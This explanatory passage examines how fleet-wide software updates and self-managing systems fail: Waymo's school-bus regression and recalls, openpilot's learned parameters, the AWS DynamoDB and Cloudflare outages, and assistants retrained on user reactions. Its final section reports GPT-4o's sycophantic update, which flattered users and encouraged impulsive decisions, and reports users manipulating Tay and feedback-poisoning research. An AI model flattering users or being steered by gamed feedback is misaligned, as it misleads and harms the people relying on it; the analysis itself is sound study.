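An iLet's learning stays in one pump and suits one wearer, whereas a commercial self-driving car keeps very little of what happens to it on the road. Its developer collects recordings from the whole fleet, trains and tests new software elsewhere, and sends the result to every car. A change, good or bad, therefore reaches thousands of cars within days or weeks. In autumn 2025, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, found that one of its releases had made cars drive past stopped school buses.

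### Seconds: a new picture of the road

A self-driving car's computer keeps a list of nearby road users, with estimates of each one's position, speed and probable next move. It updates the list many times a second.

Suppose the software gives even odds that a stationary bus ahead is picking up children, and then a camera detects flashing red lights. If the detector reports such lights 90% of the time when a bus is loading and 10% of the time when it isn't, the probability that the bus is loading rises to

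0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

A second, independent detection would raise the probability to nearly 0.99. When the car has driven on, the software drops the bus from its list. The next bus starts at even odds again, however many buses the car has met. As with MCAS, only the state estimate has changed. The neural networks that detect and predict may have millions of weights, all of which are the same as before.

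### Minutes: openpilot's learned numbers

The software in some cars also learns a few numbers about the car. The easiest example to inspect is openpilot, because its code is public. Openpilot is driver-assistance software from comma.ai that steers and controls speed while a person supervises. The limits given here come from the code as it stood in 2024, and comma.ai changes it often.

One learned number is the *steering ratio*, which is how many degrees the steering wheel turns for each degree that the front wheels turn. Another is a multiplier for the stiffness of the tyres. Both affect how fast the car turns:

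turn rate = v·δ / (L + K·v²)

Here v is the speed, δ is the angle of the front wheels, L is the distance between the axles, and K describes how much the car runs wide as it goes faster. Stiffer tyres make K smaller.

For example, a car might have L = 2.7 metres and an assumed steering ratio of 15. If the driver turns the steering wheel 30 degrees, the front wheels turn 2 degrees. At 5 metres per second K hardly matters, so the car should turn at about 3.7 degrees per second. If the gyroscope measures 3.1 degrees per second, the true ratio is probably nearer 18.

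At motorway speed, the same evidence could mean either a higher steering ratio or softer tyres. With K at 0.0043, a typical value, a steering ratio 20% higher than expected has the same effect at 30 metres per second as tyres that are 25% softer. At 5 metres per second, the higher ratio still cuts the turn rate by a sixth, but the softer tyres cut it by only about 1%. A car therefore has to drive at varied speeds to tell the two apart. Adaptive autopilots need varied signals for the same reason.

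openpilot makes these estimates with a Kalman filter. It works much like the toy learner, except that it recalculates the step size s each time from how uncertain the estimate and the measurement are. It learns only while the car is moving and the steering wheel is within 45 degrees of centre, because the formula is less accurate in sharp turns.

openpilot treats an estimate as invalid if the steering ratio is less than half or more than twice the standard value for that model of car, or if the stiffness multiplier is outside the range 0.2 to 5. It then will not engage, or hands control back to the driver if it is already steering. On some makes of car, a second program estimates the friction in the steering mechanism (not the grip of the road). This program uses projection, which moves any estimate more than 50% from the standard value to the nearest limit, and the car keeps driving.

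The steering ratio carries over from one drive to the next, unless the saved value belongs to a different model of car, but the stiffness multiplier goes back to 1 at the start of every drive. According to a comment in the code, stiffness can fall in wet conditions and then be too low on the next drive, and the software has no way to detect this. The designers chose to lose some good learning to keep a wet drive from affecting the steering on a later dry one. The iLet's saved basal doses, which can reflect several days of bad sensor readings, have no such protection.

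Tesla's owner's manuals describe another case, a camera calibration that usually takes 20 to 25 miles of driving. Calibration values like these help a car stay in its lane but don't affect whether it stops for a school bus.

### Weeks: the next release

No developer appears to have described a commercial car that retrains its driving network on board, and the available documents suggest that cars don't do this. openpilot's network arrives as a finished file with each release, and the car runs it without training it. Waymo publishes no code, but recall reports have to identify the vehicles with the fault. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's filing on the school buses, identifies them by two software release dates and states that 100% of those vehicles have the defect. If each car had been retraining its own network, nobody could tell from a release date how that car would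 behave.

One good reason to train centrally is that the fleet gathers far more experience than a single car. In October 2025, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, or roughly 650 miles per car. A single car would meet too few school buses to learn much about them.

A self-driving car usually gets no signal that it has made a mistake. If it passes a school bus that is loading children and hits no one, its sensors record an uneventful trip. A car trained on the absence of collisions would learn that passing the bus was fine. Someone has to review the recording and label the pass as an error.

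Central training also gives the developer a single version to test. If each car retrained itself, the developer would have to test the adaptation rule instead, as with the iLet. Nobody knows how to limit changes to a driving network's weights in a way that guarantees the car will stop for every school bus.

### The release of 20 August 2025

Waymo's cars had long had features to stop them from holding up priority vehicles, a group that includes public buses and school buses. The release of 20 August changed the method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Waymo does not say whether this meant new weights, new code or both. According to the filing, some encounters with school buses then went like this:

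1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for a bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm.
2. Using the new predictions, the software concluded that the car might be in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
3. The older feature made the car move off so that it would no longer be in the way.
4. The car passed the bus while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out.

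An unchanged feature can start to cause trouble when the prediction method it relies on changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature moves the car whenever the estimated probability of blocking a priority vehicle is above 0.5. For a school bus that has stopped to load, the old prediction method gives 0.4 and the new one gives 0.6. The car now drives off, even though the feature's code and threshold are the same.

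The new method could still be more accurate on average, so engineers who tested it alone on recorded traffic might have seen an improvement. Testing the older feature alone would have shown no change. The fault appears only when both run together near a loading school bus. When a change breaks something that used to work, software engineers call the fault a *regression*.

The filing gives these dates, all in 2025:

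| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Date of the release |
| Mid-September | The release is in broad use |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then passes it (the first known case) |
| 25 September | First of 12 citations |
| October | Engineers find the cause while analysing a rise in such events |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to send out a hotfix without waiting for the next regular release |
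| 5–17 November | The hotfix reaches all 3,067 vehicles in stages |
| 14 November | Last of the 12 citations |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |

Waymo reported no collisions. The last car received the hotfix eight weeks after the first known case, and more than five of those weeks passed before Waymo decided to deploy it. Waymo's monitoring had detected the event of 22 September, but its engineers identified the cause only later.

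Waymo's hotfix changed the order of priorities so that staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out comes before clearing the way for other vehicles. Waymo did not return the cars to the software they had before August. That might have been quicker, but it would also have removed every other change made since then, including any that had made the cars safer.

Developers usually guard against regressions with a *staged release*, in which they update a small part of the fleet first and then widen the release if nothing goes wrong. This can easily miss rare regressions. Suppose a fault would cause three violations a week if every car had it. If the developer gives the release to one car in 20 for two weeks, the expected number of violations is 0.3, and there is about a 74% chance of seeing none. A longer trial would help, but even 20 weeks would produce only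 three violations on average, and the rest of the fleet would have to wait that long for every useful change in the release.

### What the school districts recorded

Lawyers for the Austin school district (Austin ISD) told Waymo in a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that its cars had illegally passed the district's buses 19 times since the school year began, or about 1.5 times a week. In one case a student was still in the road. Five of the 19 came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that the cars would obey the law.

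Those five violations may not be evidence against the hotfix, because the cars involved may not have received it yet. The district's videos of all 19 violations date from between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and the rollout ended on 17 November. If the cars were still running the old software, the reassurance came too early, but the hotfix had not failed.

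Waymo refused to suspend service. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the company believed its updates had made the cars better than human drivers in these situations. Human drivers do often pass school buses illegally. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* gives a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year in the district, and at 1.5 a week Waymo's cars would account for less than 1% of them. But Waymo also has a tiny share of Austin's traffic, so a fair comparison needs the number of times each kind of driver met a stopped bus. The recall filing mentions human passing rates but doesn't give them or Waymo's own.

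In a 24 November email published by NHTSA, the head of the agency's defects office asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at those hours and whether it planned a recall for the fix (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall eight days later.

The recall filing also leaves some incidents unexplained. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) counts six violations in Atlanta from May to 11 November 2025. Waymo says the behaviour described in its filing began with the August release, so any violation in May must have had another cause.

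### Incidents after the fix

School buses continued to record violations by Waymo cars after every car had the hotfix. On 1 December, a Waymo passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to an official quoted in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*.

The best documented case took place in Austin on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigators, describes an empty Waymo that was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus. The software sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who can advise the car but does not steer it. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove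 on past the extended stop arms. Five ordinary passenger cars also passed the bus.

In this case the car had correctly stopped, then moved off because a person gave it wrong information. The hotfix could not have helped, because its rule about staying stopped for a bus with active signals doesn't apply once the software has recorded the signals as off. In the earlier example, the answer would have cut the estimated probability that the bus was loading from 0.9 to almost nothing. The software could accept a "No" only if the car's cameras agree, but the person is asked in order to settle cases where the cameras are unreliable. Waiting until the bus moves would be safer but slower.

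On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a recall fixed the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the agency found that most of the incidents it had identified came after the date on which Waymo said the remedy was complete. NHTSA will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026".

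Neither statement shows whether the hotfix worked. Bot Mutiny's blog post on the agency's filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), points out that the totals are confidential. Without them, "most" is hard to interpret, because the period after the fix was much longer than the period before it. Suppose there were 15 incidents in the nine weeks from mid-September to 17 November 2025, and 35 in the roughly 35 school weeks since. Then 70% of the incidents would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate fell from 1.7 to 1. The fleet also grew in that time, so the rate per car would have fallen further.

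Waymo's figure has a similar problem. Schools were closed for more than two months of the period since March. A citation also requires a camera or a police officer to record the violation and someone to issue a ticket, so the cars could have committed violations without being cited. Monthly counts of how many stopped school buses the cars met and how many they passed would be more informative. Waymo's cars record their surroundings, so the company could probably produce these counts, and NHTSA can ask for them.

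### Restricting where the cars drive

On 20 April 2026, during severe weather in San Antonio, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected the water and slowed the car but did not stop it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the company restricted its service the same day. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep all 3,791 affected vehicles away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. Waymo was still developing the permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

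This is an authority limit on where a car may go. It works whatever the software would do on reaching floodwater, so Waymo could impose it before anyone had found and fixed the fault. The company needs only a good forecast of where floods are likely. However, the limit does not protect cars from floods that nobody predicted, and passengers lose service on many wet days when the roads are passable.

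Austin ISD had asked for the same kind of limit in November, and its version would have been easy to enforce, since school hours are more predictable than floods. It would also have taken Waymo's cars off the road for more than eight hours of every school day, including both rush hours. That may explain why Waymo accepted the flood limit but refused this one, though the company has not said so. A narrower limit was possible in principle, such as routing cars away from known bus stops at pick-up times.

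Waymo used both approaches in a third recall. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day, began updating the software on 16 June and started to lift the restriction on 25 June. All its driverless cars had the update by 29 June.

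### The same software in every car

Those seven cars show the main risk of running the same software across a fleet. If a human driver misreads a row of cones, the next driver will often read it correctly, but every car in the fleet that reaches those cones is likely to make the same mistake. In each of these three filings, Waymo estimated that 100% of the affected vehicles had the defect. In an ordinary recall, such as one for a bad batch of brake parts, the figure can be far lower.

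A recording of one car's mistake can lead to a correction in every car, including those in cities where the mistake has never happened. Waymo's school-bus hotfix reached the whole fleet in 12 days. In an ordinary recall, owners have to take their cars to a dealer, and many never do.

A fast rollout also makes a bad update more dangerous. Waymo spread its hotfix over 12 days, which gave it some chance to notice a new fault but left cars on the road with the old one. The last of the 12 citations came during that period. Waymo sent the flood restriction to every car in a day, much as cloud companies send out configuration changes. That was reasonable because the restriction only removed places where a car could drive. An error in the map would have lost Waymo some trips, while an error in a new rule for passing buses could kill someone.

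### Rules before an update and after it

Under UN Regulation 156, which applies in the European Union, Japan and other countries that have adopted it, a manufacturer needs a certified system for managing software updates, with records of which version each vehicle has. Before releasing each update, the manufacturer must assess whether it changes anything the authorities examined when they approved that type of vehicle. If it does, the manufacturer must take the change back to them. The vehicle must check that the update is authentic. If installation fails or is interrupted, the vehicle must return to the previous version or go into a safe state.

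That last duty covers updates that fail to install, so it would not have helped with the school buses. Nothing suggests that the August release installed badly. A check by an approval authority might have helped, but only if someone had thought to test the new predictions together with the older feature beside a loading school bus. Waymo knew its software far better than an authority would, and its tests before release did not prevent the fault.

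The United States regulates mostly after the fact. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards. NHTSA does not approve vehicles or software in advance, but it investigates when something goes wrong. A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days, notify the owners and fix the defect for free. In its letter about the flood recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA also tells Waymo to submit eight quarterly progress reports followed by three annual ones, and an amended report describing the permanent remedy.

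These rules date from a time when a recall meant bringing cars back to a workshop, and they fit robotaxis awkwardly. Waymo owns all its affected cars, so it has no owners to notify. The repair may also come long before the recall. *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (Wessling, 2025) reports that in May 2025 Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles because of collisions with gates and chains, although it had dealt with the problem in an update six months earlier. Ecolo Auto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* reports that Waymo favours further discussion of how recalls should work for driving software that can be updated over time.

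The school-bus recall came after the repair, but it put on public record what the August release had changed, what the hotfix was supposed to do and the day the last car received it. Because Waymo gave that date as 17 November 2025, NHTSA could sort the incidents into those before and after the fix.

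## Cloud services that reconfigure themselves: two outages of 2025

Waymo took 12 days to send its school-bus hotfix to about 3,000 cars. At Cloudflare, whose servers filter and speed up traffic between websites and their visitors, a new setting reached 90% of servers within seconds, according to a plan the company published in December 2025. Software makes many of these changes without a person involved. On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault in such automation cut off a database service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power. A month later, another fault stopped most of Cloudflare's core traffic.

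### A loop for software that manages itself

IBM warned in 2001 that computer systems were becoming too complex for people to install, configure and tune by hand. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess (2003) described the company's proposed answer, software that manages itself according to goals set by administrators. In their design, each component, such as a database or a group of servers, has a manager program that repeats four steps. It *monitors* the component and its surroundings, *analyses* the measurements, *plans* a change and *executes* it. All four steps use a shared store of *knowledge*, such as how much work one server can do.

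An autoscaler, which adds servers to a service as traffic rises, is a common example. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many computers, includes one that runs every 15 seconds by default, according to Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*. It calculates

desired copies = current copies × measured use / target use

where a copy is one running instance of the program and "use" might be its average processor load. Kubernetes' *KEP-4951*, a design document, gives the example of 100 copies with use 7% above target, for which the formula gives 107. In practice, the autoscaler ignores differences this small, much as the F-15's dead zone ignored small errors, so that it doesn't keep adding and removing copies.

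New servers take time to start. Dellkrantz, Dürango and colleagues (2015), in *Model-Based Deadtime Compensation of Virtual Machine Startup Times*, put the delay at anywhere from tens of seconds to several minutes. Suppose a service has 10 servers that can each comfortably handle 100 requests a second, and traffic jumps from 1,000 requests a second to 1,500. A simple autoscaler checks once a minute and orders enough servers to cover the shortfall it measures. Each takes three minutes to start:

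| Minute | Servers running | Requests per server | New servers ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 150 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 150 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 150 | 5 |
| 3 | 15 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 75 | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | 60 | 0 |

The service needed five more servers and got fifteen, because the autoscaler kept reacting to a shortage it had already dealt with. A lower gain reduces the excess. If the autoscaler orders one server a minute, it starts only seven, but the service doesn't have 15 running until minute 7. Many autoscalers instead have a *cooldown*, a period after each change when they make no others. A three-minute cooldown would remove the excess here, but if traffic jumped again one minute into the cooldown, the autoscaler wouldn't respond for another two minutes.

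Dellkrantz and colleagues avoid both compromises by giving the controller a model of the service in which servers start instantly. The controller acts on the model's response times and uses real measurements only to correct the model, so it does not order the same servers twice. In simulation, with start-up delays of 80 to 120 seconds, the controller responded to a jump in traffic with little overshoot. This was a favourable test, since the simulated service followed the same queueing theory as the model. *AHPA* (2023) describes Alibaba Cloud's autoscaler, which forecasts traffic, starts servers early and generally makes at most one change every three or five minutes.

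Two loops that manage the same system can also interfere with each other. Kephart and Chess warned that when components adapt to one another, nothing guarantees that they will reach a stable state. In Amazon's outage, two copies of the same program interfered with each other even though neither was learning.

### DynamoDB: an old plan and a clean-up

DynamoDB is an AWS database service that many other services depend on. To reach it, a program looks up the service's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, which returns numerical addresses. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which software must update as servers fail or capacity is added.

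AWS had divided this job much as Kephart and Chess divide their loop. A program called the DNS Planner monitored the machines that receive DynamoDB's traffic and regularly wrote a new plan, listing which machines each name should point to and how much traffic each should get. Three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, independently carried out the plans. With invented plan numbers, the failure went like this:

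1. Enactor A checks that plan 100 is newer than the plan in force, and starts to apply it. Unusual delays force it to retry several names.
2. The Planner writes many newer plans, and Enactor B quickly applies plan 140 to every name.
3. B starts a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than 140. At the same time, A reaches DynamoDB's main name for the region and replaces plan 140 with plan 100.
4. The clean-up deletes plan 100, which is now in use. This removes every address from the record, so programs can no longer find DynamoDB.

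This is a *race condition*, a fault that depends on the order in which two processes act. A's check was correct at step 1 but out of date by step 3. AWS already made each update as a transaction. This prevented the Enactors from mixing two plans under one name, but it did not stop an old plan from replacing a newer one. A common remedy is to make the check part of the write, so that plan 100 can replace only a plan with a lower number. A's write at step 3 would then have failed. The clean-up could also skip any plan in use.

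The automation could not repair the record because the deletion had left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented every Enactor from applying later plans. AWS ran three Enactors so that updates could continue if one failed, but this did not protect against a fault in the records that all three shared.

The outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers traced it to DNS within 50 minutes and had restored the records by hand by 2:25 a.m. Customers could reconnect over the next 15 minutes, but AWS says the whole event ended at 2:20 p.m., more than 14 hours after it began. *AWS Outage* (heise online, 2025) reports that the outage disrupted Amazon's video and music streaming and made the messaging service Signal unavailable for hours.

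Other automatic systems caused much of the delay as they tried to recover. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, has a manager program that must regularly renew a lease on each physical machine. The renewals needed DynamoDB, so leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew so many at once that attempts timed out before they finished. Each failed attempt added another to the queue, and the manager made no progress until engineers, who had no established procedure for this, limited incoming work and restarted parts of the manager.

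Later that morning, AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, began to remove healthy machines. Their health checks were testing new servers whose network settings had not arrived yet, so the same server could fail one check and pass the next. These changing results overloaded the checking system, which then took more capacity out of service. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic removal, and the connection errors stopped.

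AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide, and said it would fix the race condition and add protections against incorrect plans before turning them back on. It also announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove after failed health checks, a test of the EC2 manager's recovery process, and limits on incoming work based on queue length. The load-balancer limit is an authority limit if it caps the total capacity removed and not just the speed of removal.

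### Cloudflare: a file that was too long

Cloudflare offers its customers a machine-learning model that scores how likely each request to a website is to come from a bot (an automated program). The model needs a file listing its *features*, the traits of a request it uses to make this prediction. According to Cloudflare's account of the outage (2025), software regenerated this file every five minutes and sent it to every server so that the model could keep up with new kinds of bot.

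At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, engineers changed the permissions on the database that supplied the list. The change was meant to improve security, but it also let the account that ran the query see a second set of tables. The query asked for the columns of a table with a particular name without specifying which database it was in, so it now returned duplicates. The file normally had about 60 features, and the receiving software had reserved memory for 200. The new file exceeded that limit. (Cloudflare also describes the file as having doubled in size, but doubling 60 features gives only 120, so the number must have more than tripled.)

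The oversized file crashed Cloudflare's newer traffic-handling software, and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real people.

The errors also came and went. Engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, and only the updated parts produced a bad file. With half the cluster updated, each new file had about an even chance of being bad, so the network could fail, recover five minutes later and fail again. One bad file from one updated part went to every server in the world, so the gradual update did not limit the damage. It also made the fault harder to diagnose, because engineers at first thought they were seeing an attack. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's equipment, also went down.

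Cloudflare's timeline puts the first errors at 11:28, although its text gives 11:20. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services from outside, saw failures from about 11:30. At 14:24 engineers stopped the system from making and sending new files. They then inserted an older file by hand and restarted the traffic software. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, and the last affected services recovered at 17:06.

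Once the whole cluster had been updated, the generator produced a bad file every time, so waiting for the next file no longer helped. Cloudflare already had automatic rollback for its software releases, but this was a data file and did not go through that process.

A fixed limit detected the bad file, but the software responded by crashing. The adaptive controllers used projection for out-of-range numbers, but that method does not suit a list of features. Cutting the list off at 200 entries might have given the model a meaningless set of features, so it would have been safer to reject the file and continue with the previous one.

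### Releasing data as carefully as code

In both outages, the automation did what it was programmed to do. The Enactor applied a plan that had passed its check, the clean-up deleted an old plan, and the database returned every column the account had permission to read. Testing each part alone could easily have missed both faults.

Staged release would have helped more at Cloudflare than at AWS. Cloudflare already released new software first to its own employees and then to growing shares of customers, but it sent changes everywhere at once when they were to configuration, the settings and data that running software reads. In its December plan, Cloudflare said it would treat configuration the same way as code. Configuration was never reliably safer than code, since a list of features can also stop a server.

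A small first stage is also much better at finding this kind of fault than at finding a rare one like Waymo's, because every server that received the bad file soon began to fail. If a network handles a million requests a second, a trial on 1% of its traffic covers ten thousand requests a second, so a few minutes may be enough to reveal a crash. A slight fall in the accuracy of bot detection would take longer to notice.

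Engineers can also have software check data before using it. Cloudflare's software could have rejected a file that contained duplicate features or was, say, more than 20% longer than the previous one. The company trusted the file because its own software had generated it. After the outage, one of its first promises was to check such files as strictly as user input.

The right check is less obvious for DynamoDB. Checking the contents of plans would have found nothing wrong, because Plan 100 was valid and the Planner never wrote an empty plan. The system has to check either the age of a plan when an Enactor applies it or the DNS record itself, where a simple rule could block any change that removes the last address.

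When an update is rejected, Cloudflare's systems now "fail stale", which means they keep using the last version that worked. If there isn't one, a service either "fails open" and lets traffic through without the missing check, or "fails closed" and blocks it. Cloudflare chose to fail open for bot detection, because letting in some bots for an hour does less harm than taking websites offline. Failing stale suits a list of bot features because an hour-old list is nearly as good as a new one. It is riskier for DNS records, where an old plan may send traffic to machines that no longer exist.

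### What caution costs

All these safeguards delay useful changes as well as harmful ones. If a new bot file took 30 minutes to pass through its stages, attackers using a new technique would have up to half an hour before the last servers could recognise them. Similarly, if half of a load balancer's machines really fail and a limit lets it remove only a fifth of them, it will keep sending traffic to broken machines.

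Cloudflare had a second outage on 5 December, less than three weeks after the November one, during an urgent effort to protect customers from a security flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers were gradually releasing a change that let the company's servers inspect larger requests. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so they switched it off. This seemed harmless, but they did it through the system that updates every server within seconds. Switching off the tool exposed a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years, and the outage affected about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic for 25 minutes.

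Some of the work to make changes safer caused another outage. In February 2026, Cloudflare introduced an automatic task to remove blocks of internet addresses that customers had asked it to stop announcing. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, report that the task's query left a value blank, so the server returned all the blocks instead of only those awaiting removal. The task began withdrawing them one after another. An engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of the total. At that rate, it would have withdrawn the rest in about another two and a half hours.

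Most customers were unaffected only because the changes went out slowly and a person noticed in time. Tuber and Trumic say that Cloudflare will add an automatic "circuit breaker" to stop changes that are too fast or too broad. The limit could be quite tight for removing address blocks, because customers rarely need hundreds removed at once and delaying a removal does little harm.

Cloudflare (2026) reported in May that it had finished the work that would have prevented the November and December outages. A new tool called Snapstone releases configuration in stages, monitors the results and reverses a change automatically if something goes wrong. Cloudflare says that the November file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. That is plausible for a fault the company has already studied, but it is weaker evidence of how the system would handle a new one.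 Cloudflare also says only that "most" internal configuration changes no longer spread instantly, so some may still do so.

A service can release updates in stages and still change often. In Cloudflare's system for running customers' own programs, updates go first to users of the free service and reach the most critical groups more slowly. One update can start before the previous one has finished, and during one week in spring 2026 the process ran more than 50 times. This order gives paying customers more protection from bad updates, but they also wait longer for urgent fixes.

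## Assistants retrained on their users' reactions

The automation behind the AWS and Cloudflare outages changed settings and data files, but some companies now update a language model's weights almost as routinely. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, said in March 2026 that it could release new weights for its coding agent as often as every five hours, training them on programmers' responses to the previous version. In 2025, OpenAI used its users' ratings in a slower training process and had to withdraw the resulting version of ChatGPT within days.

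### From a reaction to new weights

The process is a loop:

1. The assistant answers a question or suggests some code.
2. The user reacts, for example by accepting the code, deleting it or clicking thumbs-down.
3. Software turns the reaction into a *reward*, a number that is higher for better reactions.
4. A training program changes the weights so that answers with high rewards become more likely.
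5. The developer tests the new version and releases it to the same users, whose reactions start the next round.

Engineers call training on rewards *reinforcement learning*. In one common method, the policy gradient, each answer changes the weights in proportion to

reward × ∇ log(probability of the answer)

where the second factor is the direction of change that raises the answer's probability fastest. A reward of 0.75 moves the weights in that direction, and a reward of −0.25 moves them a third as far the opposite way.

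The assistant's developer has to decide which reactions count as good. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's system, which records a rejection if the user hasn't pressed Tab within 10 seconds. A programmer who spends 11 seconds reading a long suggestion before accepting it therefore makes such suggestions less likely. A quick acceptance can mislead too, because people sometimes accept code and then delete it. According to *The road to better completions*, GitHub judges a new model partly by how many accepted characters programmers keep.

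Unlike a model trained on a fixed dataset, an assistant retrained on its users' reactions shapes its next batch of training data through its behaviour. If a coding assistant stops suggesting tests, users can't accept or reject them, so the next batch contains no evidence that tests were useful.

The group of users who react can also change. Suppose 60 of an assistant's 100 users like flattery and 40 dislike it. If half of the 40 leave, approval of flattering answers rises from 60% to 75%, although nobody has changed their mind. Retraining on these reactions would then make the assistant more flattering.

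### Tay and what nobody knows about it

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for 18- to 24-year-olds in the United States, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It soon began posting offensive messages, and Microsoft took it offline within days. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times by the time Microsoft suspended the account, far too many for staff to have read each tweet before it was posted.

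Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) blames a coordinated attack by some users, who exploited a vulnerability during the first 24 hours. The company had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested the system, but had overlooked this attack. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* quotes a spokesperson as saying the users had abused Tay's "commenting skills".

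Neither statement explains what the vulnerability was or how Tay learned. On launch day, Fortune (2016) reported Microsoft's claims that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it and would record conversations to tailor its speech to individuals. According to eWeek, Tay first parroted users and later produced offensive messages of its own. Parroting requires no learning, because a chatbot can repeat whatever is in its context. The later messages might have come from stored phrases, retrained weights or the conversations Tay was in at the time. The public evidence doesn't establish that Tay's weights changed, although people often cite it as a model that its users corrupted through training.

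In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues found that one ordinary user's prompts and votes could change what a model trained on user ratings tells everyone. They used small models and a simulated feedback system, so the result doesn't show how well a large company's filters would prevent this.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI had trained and released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. The update of 25 April 2025 made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

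OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from 29 April, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published three days later, is more detailed and more tentative. The update had combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of memory and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

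A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while a new signal that favours flattery scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the new signal gets 20% of the total weight, the honest answer still wins:

honest: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74
flattering: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66

If another change with the same bias takes a further 20%, the order reverses:

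honest: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68
flattering: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72

An engineer who tested either change alone would have found nothing wrong, as with Waymo's August release.

The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests before release, but none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the users' reactions and later said that this was the wrong decision.

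The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because it measured ratings, preferences and usage, and the training had already rewarded ratings. A model trained to please people will probably do well on such a test. Finding the error required outside information, as it did with the sensor that reads double, and only the expert testers had supplied any.

OpenAI saw by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B test results are good.

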